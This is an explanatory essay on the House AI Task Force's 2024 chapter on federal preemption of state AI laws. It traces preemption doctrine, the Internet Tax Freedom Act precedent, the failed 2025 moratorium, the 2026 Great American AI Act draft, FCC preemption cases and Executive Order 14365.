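# The House AI Task Force's 2024 chapter on federal preemption and the dispute over state AI laws

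## The Task Force and what its preemption chapter says

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress might do about AI. Their final report, published on December 17, 2024, includes a chapter titled "Federal Preemption of State Law" (pages 23 to 30). The chapter covers whether and how Congress might use federal law to displace, or preempt, the AI laws that states had begun to pass.

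Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the Task Force in February 2024 and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The press release *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries' office, lists all the members and links to the report.

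The House took up AI later than the Senate. Senators had held a series of AI forums under Chuck Schumer, and a bipartisan Senate group had issued a short policy roadmap in May 2024. *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a podcast recorded a day after the report's release, gives some idea of how the House members worked. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had testified to them, and he described closed-door sessions in which lawmakers listened and argued for hours. He also pointed out that Obernolte, a former video game entrepreneur, was the only member of Congress with a degree in artificial intelligence.

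The Task Force's report is 273 pages long, with fifteen chapters and 66 key findings. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, put the number of recommendations at 89, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, put it at 85. Only one of them is in the preemption chapter. This fits the report's general preference for small steps, taken sector by sector. Obernolte told reporters that "it would be foolish to assume that we know enough about AI" to settle its regulation in one big bill. The internet trade association NetChoice quoted his remark with approval in *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*.

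### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption follows from this clause, because valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. The Task Force cited *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019) for the doctrine. This primer comes from the Congressional Research Service, which does legal and policy research for Congress. The later edition (Congressional Research Service, 2023) sorts the case law into express and implied preemption.

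Express preemption is preemption written into the text of a federal statute or regulation. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, forbids states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The scope of such a provision depends heavily on its exact wording, because courts have given stock phrases such as "related to" and "covering" distinct meanings. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute leaves in force.

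Implied preemption is what courts infer from a law's structure or purpose when the text is silent. Sometimes they find that federal regulation fills a whole field and leaves the states no room in it, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety and for the registration of foreign nationals. More often the dispute is over a particular conflict:

- Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws. In 2011 the Court held that makers of generic drugs could not be liable under state law for failing to strengthen a warning label, because federal law obliged them to copy the brand-name label.
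- Obstacle preemption applies when a state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against state purchasing from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had left the handling of Burma sanctions to the President.

The Court interprets "impossible" broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has found compliance impossible even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

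A federal law with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that a federal car-safety scheme blocked injury lawsuits that the statute's own preemption clause did not cover. A federal AI law with a narrow clause could therefore displace more state law than the clause mentions. The presumption against preemption favors the states. Under it, courts assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. The Court has sometimes ignored this presumption, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption has no place in express preemption cases at all. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to apply that suggestion.

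### Inside the chapter

The Task Force makes five modest findings. Congress could use preemption of state AI laws for various ends. Preemption raises complicated legal and policy questions. It can leave states room to act, subject to a floor (a federal minimum that states may exceed) or a ceiling (a federal maximum that they may not). It can take several forms. The definitions in a preemption provision have to suit its purpose.

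None of these findings is a reason for or against preemption. The chapter comes closest to listing options when it describes the forms preemption can take, which Kudrin and colleagues summarize as uniform rules for every state, a ban on state action for a set time, floors, and ceilings. The Task Force warned about the time-limited ban, often called a learning period.

Of the five findings, the one about definitions is probably the most useful to a drafter. A statute's definition of "artificial intelligence" determines which state AI laws its preemption clause overrides. If the definition covers any software that scores or ranks people, the clause could override old state rules on lending or insurance that nobody in Congress had in mind. If it covers only the largest models, most of the state laws that companies complain about would remain in force. The Task Force members knew that AI was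 hard to define and devoted an appendix to the problem.

On policy, they weighed the value of one national rule against that of flexible ones, and considered the states' ability to experiment and who has the relevant expertise. These are old arguments, and the research service's primer presents strong versions of them. Alan Untereiner, a lawyer whose defense of preemption it cites, argued that without preemption a business with national operations will face overlapping and sometimes contradictory legal regimes. He added that preemptive federal schemes leave technical rules to expert regulators rather than to city officials, elected judges and lay juries, who have a narrower view and less information.

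Opponents of preemption in the primer argue that states can no longer experiment once federal law takes over a field, that citizens have more say in a state capital than in Washington, and that state courts compensate people for harms no agency foresaw. The legal scholar Roderick Hills made a less familiar argument, that states' freedom to regulate is worth protecting even if they regulate poorly, because state regulation pushes Congress to be a more honest and accountable regulator. Preempting state law early removes that pressure.

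The Task Force did not try to settle how these considerations balance out for AI. The expertise argument is strongest where a federal agency already knows the subject, as the Food and Drug Administration knows medical devices. It is much weaker where there is no such agency and preemption would remove a state's rule without replacing it.

The chapter contains very little history to help with that weighing. One page covers internet regulation, but most of it concerns the Federal Communications Commission, a federal agency, so readers learn little from it about how Congress itself has preempted state law. The members also named a few statutes as examples, including the federal laws on health privacy, electronic signatures and children's online privacy, but did not discuss how those laws had worked out.

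The chapter also doesn't name any state AI law, although Colorado had enacted a broad AI statute in May 2024. In its coverage of the chapter, Colorado Politics (2024) noted that Colorado was among several states that had already passed AI legislation. In its *AI EoY Priorities Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024), which called for federal preemption shortly before the report came out, the technology trade group TechNet wrote that it had tracked 69 state AI bills in 2023 and 473 by October 31, 2024. Most bills fail, so the second figure overstates how much law companies had to follow, but the increase in bills had put preemption on the agenda.

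The chapter's one recommendation is that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws and regulations that already apply to AI across sectors. This was sensible, because nobody can write a decent savings clause without knowing which laws it might preserve, and much of the state law that governs AI is ordinary consumer, insurance or civil rights law that doesn't mention AI. But a catalogue of laws would not have shown how much fifty sets of rules cost a small company or how much harm they prevent, and weighing the trade-offs requires knowing both.

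No known record shows that Congress commissioned the study. The Task Force could not press for it because its work ended when it delivered the report, two weeks before a new Congress took office.

### First reactions

The Task Force's report does not call for federal preemption, but several supporters of preemption praised it as if it did. *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision* (Omaar and Castro, 2024), a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, credited the report with "calling for federal preemption" and so making a strong case for replacing the patchwork of state laws. Daniel Castro's comment in the collection by Iyer and Hendrix is more careful and refers only to a "discussion about federal preemption" that highlights the benefits of a national framework. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) thanked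 the members for recognizing "the need for a consolidated federal framework", which the report presents as one side of a trade-off rather than as a conclusion.

Other business groups stayed closer to the text. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw welcomed the sector-by-sector approach and looked forward to a preemptive national privacy law, but did not mention preempting state AI laws. NetChoice noted that even on privacy, the Task Force had declined to say how much state law a federal standard should override.

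Thierer wanted preemption as much as any of them and was the angriest. He liked most of the report, especially its tone, but wrote that it "completely punts" on the spread of state and local AI rules, and that this could make its other recommendations irrelevant. On the podcast he called a study "the lazy out" that Congress takes when it reaches an impasse. His argument was mainly about small firms. The Task Force had said it wanted more competition for the big technology companies, but he thought only those companies had the legal departments to cope with hundreds of contradictory state laws. He put the number at more than 700, though he described them as "moving in the states", so most were bills that had not yet become law.

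Kevin Frazier, the host, presented Thierer with law professor David Rubenstein's case for AI federalism, here the idea that states should test policies first and Congress should act once it can see which ones work. Thierer conceded more than his written analysis might suggest. He accepted that states could legitimately apply their existing laws to AI, and he wanted them to keep some flexibility. He objected to rules that require developers to pass a screening process before releasing anything, a model he associated with the European Union and saw spreading from Colorado to other states.

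Civil society groups that addressed preemption wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Iyer and Hendrix that Congress should not cut off the states' authority needlessly, and that "overbroad preemption will unnecessarily calcify our collective policy apparatus". Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, asked for a strong federal minimum that would support state efforts, and cited the harm done by waiting twenty years to deal with social media. Venzke and Thierer agree that state AI laws were multiplying and that some of them were flawed. But Thierer thinks a market broken up by fifty legislatures would be harder to undo than a flawed federal rule that no state may improve on, and Venzke thinks the opposite.

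The chapter got limited attention. Of the fifteen people whose reactions Iyer and Hendrix printed, ten wrote about bias, surveillance, copyright or testing and did not mention state law. Kudrin and colleagues, writing for a legal audience in February 2025, gave the chapter two neutral paragraphs and left preemption off their list of what Congress was likely to do next.

Thierer attributed the chapter's mildness to politics. He said he got "a very icy reception" when he urged the Task Force to adopt a ceiling instead of a floor. He also said he had read nearly all of the more than one hundred AI bills pending in that Congress and did not recall preemption in any of them. The law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called the report a consensus product of an evenly divided membership. A study may have been all the members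 could agree on regarding preemption. Thierer described the Task Force's two leaders as exceptions. He said that Lieu "kind of gets this" and that Obernolte had wanted some form of preemption from the first day.

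## Freezing state law during a learning period

In the Task Force's chapter, a learning period is a time-limited ban on state action while lawmakers gather information about a new technology, with or without a federal rule in place. The members warned that some learning periods have "extended indefinitely" but gave no example.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a good test of that warning because supporters of a freeze on state AI laws often cite it as a precedent, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

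### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In October 1998 Congress barred states and localities from taxing internet access for three years. It also barred them from taxing online sales more heavily than the same sales in a shop, and two states could not tax the same online sale unless they gave credit for each other's tax. A grandfather clause let thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue doing so.

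The statute, which the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) reproduces, created a 19-member commission and gave it 18 months to study the taxation of internet commerce. Eight members represented state and local governments, eight represented industry and consumer groups, and three came from the federal government. The commission could report a finding only if two-thirds of its members agreed, which meant 13 votes when every seat was filled. Either group of eight could therefore block any finding by voting together.

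The commission's term ended in April 2000, but the ban continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions before Congress made it permanent:

| Year of the law | New end date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Extended the ban to DSL broadband, let states tax internet phone calls, ordered a study of the ban's effects |
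| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Withdrew grandfather rights from states that had repealed their taxes |
| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
| 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
| 2016 | Permanent | Set June 30, 2020 as the end of the grandfather clause |

The Task Force's warning was accurate, since a three-year pause lasted more than seventeen years and then became permanent. It expired in November 2003, but Congress restored it thirteen months later. Most of the late extensions were clauses in spending bills, and the permanent ban was part of a trade bill that the Senate passed 75–20, as The Tax Adviser's *Ban on state and local internet tax* reported.

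Congress seems to have kept the ban on taxing internet access for reasons that had little to do with what it had learned. Letting the ban end would have allowed new taxes on people's internet bills, which few politicians would want to defend. Keeping it reduced state and local revenue, by up to $6.5 billion a year according to one estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. That figure rests on the generous assumption that every state would have taxed internet access if it could.

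Alvarez objects that the tax ban is a poor precedent for AI because it covered one well-defined activity. That is a fair point, but even "internet access" proved hard to define, and artificial intelligence is much harder. Some states taxed DSL connections by treating them as a telecommunications service, and Congress had to rewrite the definition of internet access in 2004 to stop them.

### The 2025 moratorium

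In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The freeze, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the reference to interstate commerce and an exemption for laws with criminal penalties were late changes.

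The section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. It didn't commission a study for the learning period or set up a body to report to Congress. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, whose Task Force had published its warning five months earlier, supported the moratorium.

The exceptions were narrower than they looked. Apart from laws with criminal penalties, a state law survived only if its main purpose and effect was to help the adoption of AI, it imposed no substantive requirement on AI that it didn't also impose on comparable systems, and any fee it charged was reasonable. Because the text joins these conditions with "and", an ordinary consumer protection statute fails on a literal reading, since no legislature passed it to help the adoption of AI. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI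 Moratorium* suggested a more generous reading, under which general laws could still apply if they treated AI and other systems alike. A court might have agreed, or might have held that a general statute doesn't "regulate" AI at all. Later versions explicitly exempted "generally applicable" laws, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, which suggests that someone thought the first text needed such an exception.

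The moratorium defined "automated decision system" broadly, as any computation that used AI, machine learning, statistical models or "data analytics" to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A credit score fits this definition, and so does a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Protecting Consumers from AI Harms* complained that the term seemed to cover any process that uses a computer. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) pointed out that age-verification software would also count. The moratorium could therefore have blocked the child-safety laws that Republican state legislators had been passing.

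The chapter found that definitions must suit their purpose, and the House text's definition did not. Supporters said they wanted to spare AI companies a patchwork of new rules. A definition for that purpose would have singled out recent kinds of AI, or state laws written specifically for AI. The House text instead covered methods of scoring people that lenders and insurers had used for decades.

In the Senate, the bill was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority but bars provisions extraneous to the budget unless 60 senators waive the objection. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore released a version in June that required states to pause their AI regulation if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that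 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was already planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision. Cruz's version also lacked the exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez argues that this could have stopped Utah from enforcing its law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The Senate parliamentarian approved a text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) quoted a critic who said the text put the whole $42 billion broadband program at stake, not only the new $500 million. A Senate Commerce Committee memo made the same argument, saying that none of Utah's $317 million allocation could go to broadband providers until the state certified that it was observing the pause. Cruz's side of the committee denied this, calling the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's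 *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the freeze. Their amendment cut the term to five years and let states enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Because of that condition, the amendment lost most of the support it might have won. The labor federation AFL-CIO, in comments that the Senate Commerce Committee published, called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, because the burden test would limit even long-standing common law. Blackburn also withdrew from the compromise, saying Congress could not block the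 states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) gives the moratorium's final term as five years, but the AFL-CIO wrote in its comments that the term was five years in the amendment and ten in the underlying bill.

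The vote is weaker evidence of opposition than it looks, since Cruz also voted to strike his own provision after the deal collapsed. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, doesn't think nearly every senator rejected the idea of a freeze. She attributes the vote to bad drafting and the contortions that reconciliation required. But opposition in the states was broad. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reports that 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter opposing the House version.

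House leaders tried again in November, when Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering a preemption clause in the annual defense bill. The same month, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reported that negotiators were trying to narrow the clause so that states could keep their powers over children's safety and transparency. Because the defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, the clause needed 60 votes in the Senate, which required support from some Democrats. The final bill did not include the clause, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

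### The argument for a freeze

Supporters of the moratorium argued that conflicting state laws are costly, that Congress needs time to write a national law, and that it would use the time to do so. *House Proposal Would Block State AI Laws for 10 Years*, from the human resources association SHRM, reports most of this reasoning. A freeze makes sense as a learning period only if all three claims are true.

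The claim about cost has some merit. Kevin Frazier, the podcast host who had questioned Adam Thierer about the Task Force's report, told a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans everywhere of its benefits. This argument is stronger than the usual one about compliance costs, because a state legislature answers only to its own voters and has little reason to consider losses in other states. Alvarez replies that few state AI laws had even taken effect. She accepts that small companies' worries about compliance "may not be baseless", but thinks large companies would gain at least as much from a freeze.

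State laws can also differ without conflicting, since a company can often comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. The House freeze was a strange remedy for inconsistency, because it would have made states uniform only by leaving them without enforceable AI rules. Hung (2026) argues that the provision should not be read as a simple assertion of uniformity, because it barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with anything.

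State laws don't stop Congress from legislating at any time, and a valid federal law would override them on the day it took effect. The best reply is Thierer's argument that fifty sets of rules would be hard to undo once companies and officials had organized themselves around them. But this supports a short freeze much better than a long one. Congress gave the internet tax commission 18 months. Alvarez points out that large language models did not exist ten years before the moratorium.

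The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that opponents consider policy experiments more valuable than uniformity because AI is changing so quickly. Utah had chosen a light approach, with regulatory sandboxes in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, while Colorado and California had written broader accountability laws. Congress could learn a good deal about which rules work by comparing the results, but a ban on enforcing those laws would end the experiment just as it began.

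The prediction that Congress would act is the weakest of the three. Congress had debated national privacy bills for years without passing one. In Kiowa County Press' *US House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*, a critic said the moratorium differed from earlier technology policy in "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace the state laws. A freeze also removes a reason for Congress to act. Alvarez notes that conflicting court rulings in the 1990s pushed Congress to pass Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Companies that already have a freeze have less to gain from a national law and may prefer to lobby for an extension. Supporters can answer that a firm end date would bring Congress back to the subject, but Congress repeatedly extended the internet tax ban.

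### A freeze with federal duties attached

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired the next proposed freeze with federal rules. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, said that it "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock writes that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

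The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the federal duties that the largest AI developers would take on in return. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a licensed outside auditor. Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could go to court alongside the federal government.

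The draft also orders a study, but only of federal laws that burden AI innovation. The chapter had recommended studying state laws as well, which the draft would freeze.

Few organized groups liked the bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor, and House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Much of the argument was over which state laws the draft would override.

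Trahan's office gave a short list of affected state laws in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with similar federal duties. It would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that the draft would affect many more laws. The group argued that the core safety work happens during development, so states that could regulate only deployment would have no power over the companies able to fix a biased or dangerous model.

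Bullock also expected broad preemption. He thought courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. On this approach, a state law that companies could satisfy only by changing how they train a model would be preempted, even if it was addressed to deployers. He considered Texas's AI statute and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions almost certain to be preempted, and thought state chatbot laws might be.

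*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock repeatedly wrote "AI development" where the draft says "model" development. The draft defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that a machine has learned. It expressly preserves state laws on what happens once a model is deployed, including laws on any product built with a model. Most state laws regulate such products. Idaho's chatbot law, for example, puts its duties on the operator, who can meet them with disclosures, filters and account settings.

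The narrower reading fits the text better. The bill would almost certainly preempt the three frontier laws, the training-data law and some California privacy rules on training automated decision tools. Most of the Texas and Colorado provisions would probably survive because they concern systems and their use. But the boundary is less clear than *A Missing Word* suggests. A company can add a watermark to an image after a model produces it, yet Trahan's office listed part of the watermarking law as preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a more neutral comparison, also expected problems where a chatbot law required changes to a model's training or testing before release. Naming the affected laws in the bill would resolve most of this uncertainty.

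Bullock's other objection holds even on the narrow reading. The bill would bar states from passing new laws on model development for three years, however much the models changed, and he expected growing risks to make stronger state laws possible during that time. He called the federal part of the draft the best yet proposed, but thought the bill would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

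Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". Only the preemption clause would expire, so if Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers and developers would keep their federal duties. That is a much better default than the 2025 moratorium's, though developers would still have strong reason to ask for an extension.

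## Overriding state law without a new statute

After the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, the Trump administration looked for ways to stop state AI laws under existing statutes. The Task Force's chapter is relevant because its internet precedents concern the power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to override state rules. AI raises the same legal question of whether an agency can displace state law when Congress has not clearly given it that power.

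A federal agency usually can't override state law without a new statute, because it may preempt state law only within the authority that Congress has already delegated to it. The Supreme Court stated this rule in a 1986 case about the FCC. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) describes two further limits. If a statute specifies how much state law it displaces, the agency may not go beyond that. And when preemption would upset the usual balance between federal and state power, courts look for an unmistakably clear statement from Congress. The task force chapter's three examples are net neutrality, municipal networks and antennas for 5G mobile service.

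### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC imposed it in 2015 by classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service", which the Communications Act lets it regulate heavily. In 2018, under new leadership, the FCC reclassified broadband as an "information service", which it has little power to regulate, and repealed the rules. It also barred states from adopting requirements inconsistent with its deregulatory approach.

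The FCC defended the bar on state rules by arguing that one internet connection carries both local and interstate traffic, so a provider could not follow a state's rule for local traffic without also applying it to interstate traffic. It also argued that Congress wanted information services left unregulated, and pointed to a 1996 provision that declares a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

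In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but threw out the preemption. The FCC had given up the power to stop states from regulating broadband when it moved broadband into a category it could barely regulate itself. The court accepted that mixed traffic can help locate the line between federal and state authority, but said that such traffic cannot create federal authority where Congress gave none. It also concluded that the 1996 provision only stated a policy and gave the FCC no power.

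Judge Stephen Williams dissented, and his argument matters for AI because the Trump administration also wants a national policy of light regulation. He objected that under the majority's ruling, the FCC could protect a strict national policy from state interference but not a permissive one, although the choice to leave an industry alone can be just as deliberate. He complained that a deregulatory regime had become "a Cinderella-like waif". The majority answered that Congress could have let the FCC cancel state law "just by washing its hands" of its own authority, but had not done so. The majority seems right about the statute, even if Williams had the better policy argument.

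The majority left one route open. The FCC could still try to show that a particular state law undermined the parts of its order that the court had upheld. Internet providers soon tested this, and lost twice:

- California passed a law that largely restored the 2015 rules. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld it, reasoning that a decision not to regulate can displace state law only if the agency had the power to regulate in the first place.
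- New York required providers to offer low-income households broadband for $15 or $20 a month, depending on speed. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit found that the FCC had no authority over broadband prices and so could not preempt the law.

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality rules, holding that the Communications Act requires the agency to treat broadband as an information service. Earlier courts had let the FCC choose the classification because the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. The Sixth Circuit's decision strengthened the states, because the FCC can no longer easily regain power over state broadband laws by reclassifying the service. The Congressional Research Service concludes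 that states are "largely free" to regulate broadband.

The Eighth Circuit has ruled differently. Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* describes two rulings on internet phone calls in which the court sided against Minnesota's regulators. In the second, from 2018, it held that states may not regulate information services at all, because doing so would conflict with a federal "policy of nonregulation". When the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2019, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that he doubted whether an agency's policy counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. He reasoned that the executive branch could otherwise make law by declining to act.

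### Municipal networks

In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's refusal to override a state law. The chapter's account leaves the impression that the FCC tried to override the law and the Court stopped it.

In 1997 Missouri barred its cities from selling telecommunications services. A group of cities and city-owned utilities asked the FCC to preempt the ban under section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids states from "prohibiting the ability of any entity" to provide such services. They argued that "any entity" included cities. The FCC criticized Missouri's policy but concluded in 2001 that Congress had not clearly meant to interfere with a state's control over its own cities. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the FCC went to the Supreme Court to defend its refusal. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners*,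 which listed FCC lawyers as counsel, argued that section 253 should not be read to preempt such laws.

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) explains why preempting a state's limits on its own cities would have strange results. If federal law removes a state limit on cigarette advertising, a cigarette company can advertise. But a city freed from a state ban on running a phone network may still lack the legal authority and money to run one, because both come from the state. Preemption might also prevent a state that had once let its cities into the business from ever withdrawing that permission. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress had intended these results, and added that the phrase "any entity" was in any case not clear enough to interfere with a state's control of its own government.

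In 2015, eleven years after *Nixon*, the FCC itself tried to preempt state laws, in Tennessee and North Carolina, that restricted where and how cities could offer broadband. To get around *Nixon*, it distinguished a state that keeps its cities out of the market from one that lets them in and then restricts them. It relied on section 706 of the Telecommunications Act, which directs the agency to remove "barriers to infrastructure investment" but does not mention preemption. In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit rejected the distinction. Since a state could have banned city networks outright, it made little sense to say that it could not allow them with conditions. This would have been a better case for the chapter to cite than *Nixon*. It is also a better example of municipal broadband, since the Missouri statute in *Nixon* has an exception for "internet-type services".

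The agency first recognized the limits of its power and later, under political pressure, stopped recognizing them. The chapter's error matters because a reader might instead take *Nixon* as a story about an overreaching agency.

*Nixon* applies directly to only a narrow set of AI laws. Its clear-statement requirement protects a state's control over its own government, so it would help a state defend rules on how its agencies and cities use AI. The state would need a different defense for a law that regulates private AI companies, as Colorado's 2024 act mostly did.

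### 5G antennas

The FCC had much more success with 5G. These networks need large numbers of small antennas, often on street poles, and cities control the permits. In 2018 the FCC issued one order prohibiting local moratoriums on new telecommunications equipment and another limiting the fees that cities could charge. The second order presumed fees of up to $270 a year per small antenna to be acceptable. It also gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure.

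The Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of this in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), rejecting only the limits on cities' rules for how antennas look. Footnote 12 of the chapter appears to cite the wrong case instead.

The FCC won because Congress had already preempted most of what the orders covered. Section 253 and another provision, section 332, forbid local rules that prohibit phone service or have that effect, and section 332 also requires cities to act on applications within a reasonable time. The FCC was defining "effect" and "reasonable." The cities also argued that the orders unconstitutionally forced them to carry out a federal program, but the court rejected this because it saw the orders as giving private companies a federal right to build. Even this authority may have weakened. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier rulings on the FCC's power to interpret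 section 332 relied on the now-abolished *Chevron* doctrine.

In its order on moratoriums, the FCC rejected some cities' defense that their freezes were temporary, partly because some of the freezes had no end date and cities kept extending others. The Task Force had the same worry about learning periods for AI.

### From the FCC to AI

Section 253 preempts state barriers to offering a telecommunications service, but no federal statute does the same for AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration nevertheless told the FCC to consider whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act. Spiwak thinks an attempt to preempt on that basis would almost certainly fail, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a telecommunications service. If the FCC can't stop a state from setting the price of broadband, which is at least a communications service,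 he considers its chances against a state law on hiring software "slim to none".

Spiwak's conclusion carries some weight because he would like the opposite result. He heads the Phoenix Center, a policy group, and wants Congress to preempt state AI laws quickly. He also worries about the FCC winning, because a reading of the Communications Act broad enough to reach AI would give the agency power over much of the economy, and a later administration could use that power to regulate.

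### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, after Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. An executive order cannot itself preempt state law, because the President has no general power to legislate. This one instead directs agencies to use whatever powers they already have:

- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on the grounds that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
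- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny those states the broadband money left over after network construction. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when its governing statute preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

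An order to sue doesn't supply a legal ground for the lawsuits. The commerce argument is the broadest of the grounds listed, but the Supreme Court made it harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement even though nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states. That ruling leaves a state AI law in a fairly strong position if it treats local and outside companies alike.

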